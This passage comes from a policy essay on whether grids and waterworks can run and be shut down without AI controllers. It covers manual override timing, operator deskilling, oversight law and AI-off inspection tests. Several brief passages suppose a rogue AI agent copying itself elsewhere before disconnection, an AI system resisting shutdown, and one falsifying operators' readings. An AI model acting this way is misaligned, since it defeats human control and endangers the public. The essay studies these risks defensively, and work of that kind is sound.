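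Limiting remote access addresses the danger more directly than a rule about where a device was made, because an American inverter that accepts commands from its maker's server can also be shut down through that server. Neither measure would have stopped the attack on the smaller Polish plant, which came through a domestic grid operator's network.

The European Union is also trying to reduce its dependence on foreign clouds. In April 2026, the European Commission awarded European providers a tender worth up to €180 million over six years for "sovereign" cloud services. A European provider may be safer from foreign political pressure, but its login servers can still fail. IÉSEG's *Cloud tech outages* explains that the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive leads critical operators to demand equivalent resilience from their suppliers.

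Operators can also seek local control through their contracts. Crowell & Moring recommend reviewing commercial as well as technical arrangements that could prevent a plant from isolating itself. For the AI controller and pumps at a waterworks, useful terms might be:

- The pumps' hand controls, alarms and stop function work for 90 days with every outside connection cut.
- No licence can expire or lock the equipment during that time.
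- Staff have local accounts that need no outside identity service.
- The vendor can log in only when staff open the connection, and cannot disable the equipment.
- The waterworks holds the programs, passwords and tools needed to rebuild the system.
- The vendor names every other company on which the service depends.

The 90 days match the isolation period in Australia's CI Fortify guidance. A small waterworks may not get these terms. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that smaller firms have little power to negotiate with dominant cloud providers. A legal requirement would strengthen the waterworks' position, because a vendor could not sell to any regulated utility without offering local operation.

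Contract terms mostly compensate the waterworks after a failure, which doesn't help an operator who has to stop a pump. The waterworks should therefore unplug the outside connections during the acceptance test, before it makes the final payment. It should repeat the test after major updates, which can add new dependencies.

Cost is the main objection. Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure*, says that running disconnected requires "a ton of resources on hot standby" and that many companies won't pay for it. This is a serious objection to duplicating a whole cloud control centre on site, but a weaker one to providing a hand switch, a local login and a printed procedure for a few critical breakers or pumps. Staff could use these to stop the equipment, but to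 keep a large network running they would still need readings and communications that don't depend on the cloud.

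## Whether manual overrides work when operators no longer run systems unaided

A hand switch and a printed procedure help only if someone can tell when to use them and can run the equipment afterwards. People learn both skills by running the equipment, and automation takes that work away from them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, often the rare and difficult tasks. The operators then have to do these tasks with less practice than people who ran the plant by hand every day.

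Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly in a few steps, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched screens for years may have lost this skill, and may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own corrections.

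A more reliable system gives operators even less practice. If a waterworks has five crews and someone must take over from its AI chlorine controller once a year, each crew does so about every five years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

She was writing about conventional automation, so keeping machine learning out of a control room would not solve the problem. But AI could make it worse. Conventional controllers mostly take over routine adjustments, while AI that sorts alarms, diagnoses faults or drafts switching plans also takes over some of the thinking. Studies of pilots suggest that people lose thinking skills faster than manual ones.

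### How long a takeover takes

To take over, an operator has to notice the problem, understand the state of the process, decide what to do, do it and bring the process back to a steady state. A manual override works only if

time to notice + understand + decide + act + stabilise < time until serious harm

Automation tends to lengthen the first two steps. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, as a chlorine pump wears out, the controller runs it faster, and the chlorine reading stays normal until the pump reaches full speed, so the operator sees a problem only when there is no spare capacity left.

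Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to the controls by an alarm hasn't had that preparation. On a large grid, nobody could work out the state of the system from raw readings. Choi and colleagues report that US transmission control centres process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

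Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 30,000 MW of generators with an inertia constant of four seconds, and it suddenly loses 3,000 MW of supply. By the formula used earlier for black start, the frequency at first falls by 50 × 3,000 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30,000), or about 0.63 Hz per second. If relays start disconnecting customers at 49 Hz, the dispatcher has 1.6 seconds at that rate to prevent it. Even if the grid lost only 300 MW and the governors did not respond, the dispatcher would have 16 seconds, too little time to work out what had happened.

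No one can correct a learned controller during such a fall in grid frequency. A dispatcher can still switch it off in advance, for example before a storm, and rely on governors and fixed relays. People can take over again once the frequency has settled, as PJM's operators did in July 2026.

Operators have much more time at a waterworks with full tanks. Suppose the AI controller has added too much chlorine and a fixed trip has shut the works down, with 3,000 cubic metres of good water in the tanks. The table shows how an operator might restart the works without the AI. The half hour for understanding the plant is based on Bainbridge's account of shift changes, and the other times are illustrative.

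| Step | What the operator does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Responds to the alarm | 10 |
| Understand | Checks flows, tank levels and both chlorine analysers | 30 |
| Decide | Chooses to restart without the AI controller | 10 |
| Act | Sets the pump by hand from the printed dosing table | 20 |
| Stabilise | Tests the water until the chlorine stays within limits | 60 |

The takeover takes two hours and ten minutes. The tanks last six hours at a demand of 500 cubic metres an hour and three hours at the morning peak of 1,000, so the override works in both cases. But if nobody is on site and the on-call operator lives an hour away, the takeover takes three hours and ten minutes, which is ten minutes too long at the morning peak.

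Bainbridge thought people could shut a process down manually if they had several minutes to work out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators might gain time with responses they had practised until they needed no thought. For failures within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said nobody should build the process.

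By this standard, manual override is realistic for a waterworks with storage, but not for fault protection or the first seconds of a drop in grid frequency. Disconnecting a data centre is simple, and a dispatcher can rehearse it and do it within minutes, although a rogue agent may have copied itself elsewhere by then. Rebalancing the grid afterwards takes longer and requires more understanding.

### What pilots and doctors lose

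No published study appears to have timed grid or water operators taking over from a machine-learning controller. The closest evidence comes from cockpits and hospitals.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots mostly still flew well by hand, although only two ever practised with all the automation off. During arrivals, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds when flying by hand from basic instruments and 8% with the autopilot on, but this difference could be due to chance.

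The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Most could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what came next.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults. When an altimeter began to give false readings, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

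The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who regularly navigated unaided, so we can't tell from it how many of the errors automation caused. Casner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives better evidence of forgetting. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

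This pattern probably applies to control rooms better than the exact numbers do. A dispatcher, too, has to keep track of a changing system, remember the next step and recognise a false reading. A waterworks operator may remember how to set the pump but no longer be able to tell which chlorine analyser is reading correctly. Bainbridge expected hand skills to decline more than these studies found, with people losing the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when.

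The best-known evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. After that, the doctors used the AI on some days and worked without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

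Lost skill may not explain all of that fall. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when working without it. A lapse in attention might disappear in an emergency, when everyone knows the AI is off.

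A Norwegian trial found no comparable loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but showed no significant gain or loss afterwards.

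The two results can be partly reconciled. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial may have missed a moderate loss of skill. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling.

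The Norwegian design is closer to an emergency shutdown because it removed the AI altogether. But the researchers averaged each doctor's results over many examinations after the removal, which would mostly hide a bad first day, and the first day matters most in an emergency. The doctors in both studies also kept steering the instrument themselves while the AI marked suspicious spots. An operator whose AI controller runs the whole process gets no such practice and could lose more skill.

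### Rules that assume people can oversee AI

A law that relies on people to take over may make things worse if they often cannot do so. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) compared the human oversight required by 41 policies from around the world with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that the evidence does not support these policies, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform that oversight.

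His second criticism is that these rules make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify an algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend by saying that an official will review each decision. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button, which a waterworks could use in the same way. It could point to the button to justify depending on a controller that nobody can replace, then blame the night operator for not pressing it in time.

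Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default answer in US policy on government AI. But in an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

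Green's argument applies only partly to physical equipment. He was writing about decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where the official has no direct way to check a prediction at the time. The waterworks operator has a second chlorine analyser, so they can notice an overdose without being a better judge than the model. A dispatcher who has only an AI forecast of voltage collapse is in much the same position as Green's official.

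Green doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide without human oversight. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify that use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review and approve both. For a utility, the evidence could come from timing its own staff as they take over from the algorithm. Publishing the details might help an attacker, so a regulator could review them in confidence.

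### Keeping the skill through practice

Defenders of manual override reply that aviation has faced this problem for decades and has ways to manage it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* concludes from aviation that skill loss is predictable and reversible if people actively address it. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US aviation regulator has issued several notices telling airlines that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills.

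*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The automatic flight system handed control to the crew after a sensor gave faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. Investigators listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes.

But practice helps only if it covers the skills that people lose. In Casner and colleagues' study, 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off while a computer still showed them how to move the controls. None practised navigating without the flight computer, the task they did badly on. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the simulated faults no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. A utility could make the same mistake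 by having staff set a pump by hand using a dose from the AI. A better drill would also remove the AI's advice and include a fault that staff don't expect.

The research gives only a rough guide to how often people should practise. The 1971 pilots had lost cognitive skills after four months, but the experiment didn't show when the decline began. US rules let pilots go six months without flying before they lose the right to fly on instruments. A drill every three or four months would be a reasonable starting point for diagnosis and planning. Investigators of the Iberian blackout recommended a restoration test every three years, which can reveal a bad plan but is too infrequent to keep anyone in practice.

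Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. She knew of one automated plant where operators would switch to manual on their own initiative unless managers stayed through the night. Where live practice isn't possible, she recommended simulators. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she also wanted training to teach general strategies.

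There appears to be no published figure for the cost of AI-off drills, but practice need not be expensive. The learned controller at the Japanese distillation column used 40% less steam than manual control, and an hour of manual control in every 12-hour shift would reduce the average saving to about 37%. If a utility gave each of 20 operators four eight-hour practice days a year, it would need 640 hours of cover, or roughly a third of a full-time job. Instructors and a simulator would cost extra. Live practice also carries some risk for customers. Doing it at quiet times reduces that risk but gives staff less practice at working under pressure.

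### What training cannot restore

A drill can fail because the waterworks no longer has enough people, usable instructions or controls that work by hand, even if the operators have kept their skills. More training would not fix any of these problems.

| What is missing | How it shows in a drill | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The operator misreads the analysers or sets the wrong dose | Practice |
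| Staff | Nobody is free to test the water while the operator adjusts the pump | Hiring, or agreements to share staff with neighbouring utilities |
| Written procedures | The dosing table is for a pump that the works has replaced | New measurements and a rewritten table |
| Local controls | The pump accepts commands only through the AI vendor's software | New equipment |

The Ukrainian companies attacked in 2015 still had both the staff and the hand-operated breakers they needed. A utility that spends heavily on simulators but removes its hand controls would have skilled operators who couldn't run the system manually.

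As staff leave, utilities can gradually lose the skill to run their systems manually without noticing. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If a tenth of a waterworks' operators leave each year, about 35% of those who ran it before the AI (seven in a team of 20) will remain after ten years, and 12% (two) after twenty.

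Experienced operators can refresh their skill at running a plant by hand, but new staff have to learn it from someone, and after twenty years only two veterans may still know how the plant behaves without its controller. A waterworks should therefore have its experienced operators run the plant by hand, record the settings they use and train their successors before most of them leave. It should also check that a new pump has working hand controls before scrapping the old one, because adding them later could mean shutting down part of the works.

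## Whether the requirements can be enforced as automation deepens

Failures to prepare for an AI shutdown can stay hidden for years. A waterworks could keep an outdated dosing table, or a utility could lose its last dispatcher who can work unaided, without customers noticing. Enforcing a rule therefore requires a way to check compliance before an emergency. The table compares the main instruments and proposals on that basis.

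| Instrument | Status | What triggers it | What someone checks, and who | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | A plant relies on a safety function | Design evidence and failure probability; a safety assessor | None of their own | 2010 and 2016 editions in use |
| NERC standards | Binding | Owning or running bulk-grid equipment | Plans, records and some tests; regional auditors | Fines and required repairs | In force |
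| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding | The use the provider intends | The provider's own assessment; national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 for infrastructure |
| Montana law | Binding | "Critical" AI controls critical infrastructure | Whether a risk policy exists; no inspector named | None stated | Signed in April 2025 |
| H.R. 9917 | Bill | The AI system's computing cost and revenue | Ability to shut down; Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Not in force |
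| UK new clause 12 | Proposed amendment | Operating a data centre | Shutdown equipment, secure channels and exercises; regulations would settle who | Criminal offence | Not in force |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary | The owner's choice | Nothing | None | December 2025 |
| CI Fortify | Voluntary | The owner's choice | Isolation and recovery; pilot assessments in the US | None | October 2025 in Australia, May 2026 in the US |
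| 72-hour AI-off test | Proposal | Running an essential plant | Ability to run without AI; inspector not settled | Not settled | Not in force |

Only NERC's standards currently combine a legal duty with outside audits and fines. They become mandatory once FERC approves them, and FERC can also enforce them itself, according to the Federal Register. The section of the Montana Code Annotated on AI-controlled infrastructure is much weaker. It contains no penalty, so an inspector could do little more than ask to see a policy. None of the rules in force requires an owner to prove that a system can run without AI.

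### Defining AI

A ban on AI needs a definition of AI that an inspector can apply to a device. CISA's definition, taken from US law, is arguably broad enough to cover an ordinary relay.

A ban limited to machine learning would spare the relay, but vendors could evade it by relabelling their products. CISA treats machine learning and traditional statistical modelling as different techniques, although both can derive their parameters from data. A vendor could therefore sell a small neural network as a "statistical estimator" or as "adaptive protection", and an inspector would have to argue about the boundary between the two techniques.

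A regulator could avoid that argument by asking whether people can check the device. The supplier would have to provide a written rule that an engineer could use to work out the device's response to any input. A formula with three fitted coefficients would pass and a large neural network would fail, whatever the vendor called them. But some conventional relays contain so much code that they might fail too. The regulator would have to accept other evidence for those, such as a record of how engineers specified and tested the code, and vendors would then press for the same treatment for learned models.

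### Finding a model inside a device

Even with a good definition, the inspector has to find the learned components. CISA advises owners to ask vendors how they embed AI in their products and to request a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's software components with their suppliers and versions. SBOMs are mainly used for security, because they let an owner quickly find the devices that contain a component when someone discovers a flaw in it.

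An SBOM can also reveal AI by listing a well-known machine-learning library. The inspector can then ask what the library does, and a computer could search thousands of SBOMs for such names. But the library's presence doesn't show whether the model only sorts maintenance records or can block a trip. According to CISA, an SBOM's minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. The G7's cybersecurity working group has discussed extra entries to describe AI systems.

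A small model may not appear in a device's software bill of materials (SBOM). A neural network with ten inputs, 16 units in its middle layer and one output has 193 fitted numbers (160 + 16 + 16 + 1), which take up 772 bytes at four bytes each. A programmer could write them straight into a relay's firmware, its built-in software, without using a machine-learning library. To an inspector, they would look much like a calibration table. A model on the vendor's servers might not appear in the SBOM either, which is why CISA tells owners to ask where vendors host their models.

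Taking devices apart is slow and can still miss the models. If a utility has 200 devices and ten contain undeclared models, an inspector who examines 20 at random has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten, even if the inspector always recognises a model. A signed statement from each vendor, with a penalty for a false one, would cover all 200 devices. It would work against careless vendors and most dishonest ones, but not against a supplier that doesn't know what is in a component it bought from another company.

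Owners also find it hard to keep accurate records of much simpler facts. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025) reports that FAC-008, the standard on safe load limits for power lines and other equipment, has been among the three most frequently reported operations and planning standards for five years. An inventory of learned models would be at least as hard to maintain, because updates can change a model without anyone visiting the equipment.

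### When the stated purpose no longer fits

The EU AI Act relies on the provider's description of what a system is for, and the European Commission's draft examples show how difficult that is to police. They exclude robots that patrol heating plants because the robots can only detect problems, but include an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, which also only detects problems. They also include a translation tool that helps a transport control centre talk to drivers. The vendor of a leak detector could probably cite an example for either classification.

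An authority could compare the vendor's description of an AI tool with how the customer uses it. The head of each control room would sign a short statement for each tool, listing the decisions staff use it for. This would catch a vendor who sold an "optimisation" tool that dispatchers were using to plan shutdowns, but someone would have to keep the statement up to date.

Operators can come to rely more on a tool even if the tool stays the same. Suppose a utility installs an AI tool that proposes switching plans for dispatchers to approve. In the first year dispatchers alter one plan in five, and by the fifth year only one in 200. The software, its permissions and the manual have not changed, but the tool now in effect plans the switching. Neither NERC's change-control rules nor the AI Act would clearly require a review.

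The adviser's logs would record how often dispatchers altered its plans, but a low figure could mean either that dispatchers had stopped checking the plans or that the plans had become very good. A better trigger would be the time since staff last did the task unaided. If nobody on the present roster had planned a switching sequence without the adviser for four months, the regulator could treat the adviser as the operator and require a drill. (In the 1971 experiment, trained pilots had lost procedural skills after four months.) An auditor could check this from shift records without examining the software.

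### Who pays for the fallback

Owners have a financial reason to let a fallback decay, because they pay for it and other people receive most of the benefit. Suppose a fallback costs a utility $1 million a year and would prevent $300 million of harm in a shutdown that happens once a century. The fallback is worth $3 million a year to society. If only a tenth of the harm would fall on the utility, the fallback is worth $300,000 a year to its owner, which would lose $700,000 a year by maintaining it.

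A large enough fine could change that calculation. If an inspector came every three years and always noticed a missing fallback, the fine would have to exceed $2.1 million per visit. For comparison, RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* (2026) reports that Georgia Power agreed to pay $175,000 to settle violations of NERC's standards. One settlement doesn't show how large fines usually are, and the violations may have been minor, but a penalty of that size would not make the utility in this example maintain its fallback.

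The regulator could instead let the utility recover the $1 million from its customers, and fine it only if it takes the money without keeping the fallback ready. Grid operators already pay in advance for black-start capability, and the same approach would suit manual operation of a grid or waterworks.

### What NERC's auditors find

NERC's record shows how mature enforcement of such duties works. In the first half of 2025, NERC and its six regional bodies received 863 reports of possible violations, nearly 80% of which companies had identified through their own controls. Fewer than 10% of the cases processed in that period posed a moderate or serious risk. Over five years, companies completed about 80% of their corrective work within six months of the report.

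RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that the backlog of violations fell by nearly half in 2025. FERC's staff also audit some companies directly. In the 2025 fiscal year they found that most cybersecurity processes met the standards, though some potential violations and risks remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

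This is good evidence that a regulator can get many companies to report and correct their own lapses. NERC regards a high share of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at detecting problems. But companies can report only the lapses they recognise. A company can find a forgotten password change in its records, but it may not notice an unrecorded dependence on a vendor's model until the model stops.

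CIP-010, the standard companies would have to rely on to detect a retrained model, was among the three cybersecurity standards with the most reported noncompliance. This suggests that companies already make mistakes when they track ordinary software changes, and weekly model updates would add to that work. It doesn't prove that change control is failing, because NERC expects high numbers for standards that apply to frequent activities.

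NERC's rules also require the regional bodies to give notice of an intended audit 270 days ahead and to send a formal notification letter 90 days ahead. Long notice is reasonable when auditors need thousands of documents, but a control room that had not worked without its AI for years could use those nine months to retrain its staff. The auditors would then learn little about how it would have coped without the AI on an ordinary day.

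### Backup units that failed in the cold

Black-start units are a closer parallel, because their owners must keep a rarely used ability ready and regulators already check the plans that rely on it. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) reports that more than 150 units that utilities had designated for black start, with about 19,000 MW of capacity, suffered outages during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

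Something similar happened in Texas in February 2021. FERC's *Item A-3* confirms that Winter Storm Uri made some black-start units unavailable. A news report reposted by Heins in *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* cites federal investigators as finding that 82% of the state's 28 black-start units had an outage, ran at reduced output or failed to start.

Neither storm caused a complete blackout, so nobody knows how many units would have restarted the grid. Some units had problems for only part of the storm. Still, the figures show that a unit in a restoration plan can be unavailable in the weather that makes a blackout more likely.

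NERC's follow-up survey found gaps that a routine test would miss. About half of the units surveyed can run on a second fuel, such as oil. Most of their owners test them on the main fuel, and only a few reported a test start on the alternative. At least one unit has to start on gas before it can switch fuels, so its second fuel would not help if the gas supply had already failed. Of the 11 regional coordinators surveyed, only three had set a minimum for backup fuel. Among 79 companies that answered a question on contracts, 42% had no firm contract for fuel supply, transport or both, which gives them lower priority for gas during a cold-weather blackout.

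A manual fallback for AI could have the same weaknesses. A utility might test its manual procedures while the vendor's login server is working and the AI's forecast is still on display, as an owner tests a dual-fuel unit on gas. After Elliott, investigators asked whether unannounced tests would help, but none of the nine recommendations in NERC's study calls for them. The study recommends that planners consider regular starts on the alternative fuel, in cold weather where practical, and accepts tabletop exercises where winter tests are impractical. A tabletop exercise can expose a missing step in a procedure, but it doesn't test whether a frozen valve will open.

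### Banning components or testing performance

A ban and a performance test have different weaknesses, so the choice depends partly on which failure a regulator fears most.

| Difficulty | Ban on learned components | Test with AI switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Defining AI | The whole rule depends on the definition | The owner still needs a list of functions to switch off |
| A hidden model | The owner may break the ban without knowing | The model keeps running and improves the result |
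| Growing reliance on an adviser | An adviser outside the banned area can still take over the thinking | The test shows whether staff can do the task |
| An AI system that resists shutdown | A complete ban removes its access | A cooperative tool's shutdown proves little about a hostile one |
| Cost to customers | They lose any improvement the AI would have brought | The test may itself cause an outage |

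The ban suits the few devices that must obey a stop command, because a single hidden model there could block a shutdown. The test suits a control room, where AI may be useful every day and the main worry is whether people can manage without it. A regulator could run such a test at one control centre as follows:

1. The owner lists every AI function that operators use or that can affect what they see, and states how to switch each one off.
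2. The inspector chooses a day within a six-month window and tells only one senior manager. The test does not start during a storm or a shortage of reserves.
3. At the start, the inspector has the listed functions switched off and closes the connections to AI suppliers. A second team stands by with the AI ready to return.
4. The ordinary shift runs the grid for 12 hours, including a shift change and the daily peak.
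5. During that time, a pumping station stops drawing 50 MW without warning. The shift also receives a simulated order to disconnect a named data centre and keep it disconnected.
6. The inspector records every limit breached, by how much and for how long, along with the time to stable control and any action by the second team.
7. The owner passes if control is stable within 30 minutes of each disturbance, no breach lasts longer than the equipment can tolerate and the second team never has to act.

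"Stable" needs a precise definition because a grid can return to its limits and then leave them again. The inspector could count control as stable from the moment every reading is in its normal range, provided they all stay there for the next half hour. If voltage left its range at 10:12, returned at 10:20, left again at 10:35 and returned for good at 10:41, the time to stable control would be 29 minutes from the first breach. The test includes a disturbance because on a calm day nothing might leave its range. The inspector should also compare the breaches with those on similar days when the AI was running, since some happen even then.

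Passing would show that an ordinary shift could run the grid for 12 hours without the listed functions, but not that staff could do so for three months or while an AI system was falsifying their readings. One pass is also weak statistical evidence. Even if a centre passed ten independent tests in a row, its true chance of failing the next could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Results from many centres would give better evidence about the industry as a whole.

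An owner could cheat on the test by leaving a model off the list. Closing outside connections would expose some omissions, and the inspector could look for others by checking a few devices. The owner could also keep its best people on shift for the whole six-month window, though that would be expensive. Less obviously, it could have the AI write the next day's generation schedule before the test, then follow it during the test. To prevent this, staff would have to discard the schedule and prepare their own.

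Owners would have a reason to leave models off the list if the penalty for failing the test were heavier than the penalty for hiding a model. The regulator should punish concealment heavily and respond to a first failure mainly by ordering repairs. NERC already has streamlined procedures for violations that pose little risk, so the idea would not be new to utilities.

The test would put customers at some risk. If one test in 1,000 caused an outage costing $50 million, the average cost would be $50,000 per test. At that rate, testing 100 control centres once a year would cause about one such outage every ten years. Utilities would reasonably want protection from fines for outages caused by an inspector's test. Staff might also mistake a real emergency for part of the exercise, so the inspector would need a code word that ends the test at once.

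### The case for a short list of switches

Optimists about enforcement can reply that most of these difficulties come from trying to regulate too much. The physical devices that stop a system are few, and an inspector can see them. In the July 2024 event in Virginia, about 60 data-centre connection points lost load. If each took half a day to inspect, two inspectors working separately could check all 60 in 15 working days.

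A rule for such switches could require, without mentioning AI, that a person be able to open the breaker by hand and lock it open, and that no programmable device be able to prevent the opening or reclose the breaker while it is locked. This would exclude conventional software as well as neural networks, so relabelling AI as conventional software would not evade the rule. An inspector would trace the mechanism from the handle to the breaker, then take the breaker out of service and test it, regardless of what suppliers said about its purpose. The handle would work the same way however much the dispatcher had come to rely on an AI adviser.

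Inspection of physical protection is already routine. NERC's standard PRC-005 requires owners to maintain relays, station batteries and the circuits that trip breakers. According to RTO Insider, it had the most reported violations of any operations and planning standard in 2025, but the total was only 89, compared with more than 800 for five cybersecurity standards combined. The comparison is rough, because the cybersecurity standards cover more frequent activities and nobody knows how many lapses went unreported. But it shows that auditors can enforce a duty to maintain trip equipment.

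This reply is convincing for disconnecting a site. The rule would also have to cover the site's batteries and backup generators to stop the computing, but these too are physical and can be counted. Someone still has to reach the switches in time, and staff need a safe place to stand when they open a high-voltage breaker. Owners may also stop buying equipment with hand controls as remote operation becomes normal, so a rule would cost much less if it applied before the next round of replacements.

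A regulator would need performance tests to find out whether people could rebalance the grid or dose water with treatment chemicals after an emergency shutdown, because a list of hand switches cannot show this. Nobody yet has the data to say how long people should reasonably take to regain stable control. The first few years of tests could supply those data, with no penalty for slow results, while the rule on hand switches would apply in full from the start.
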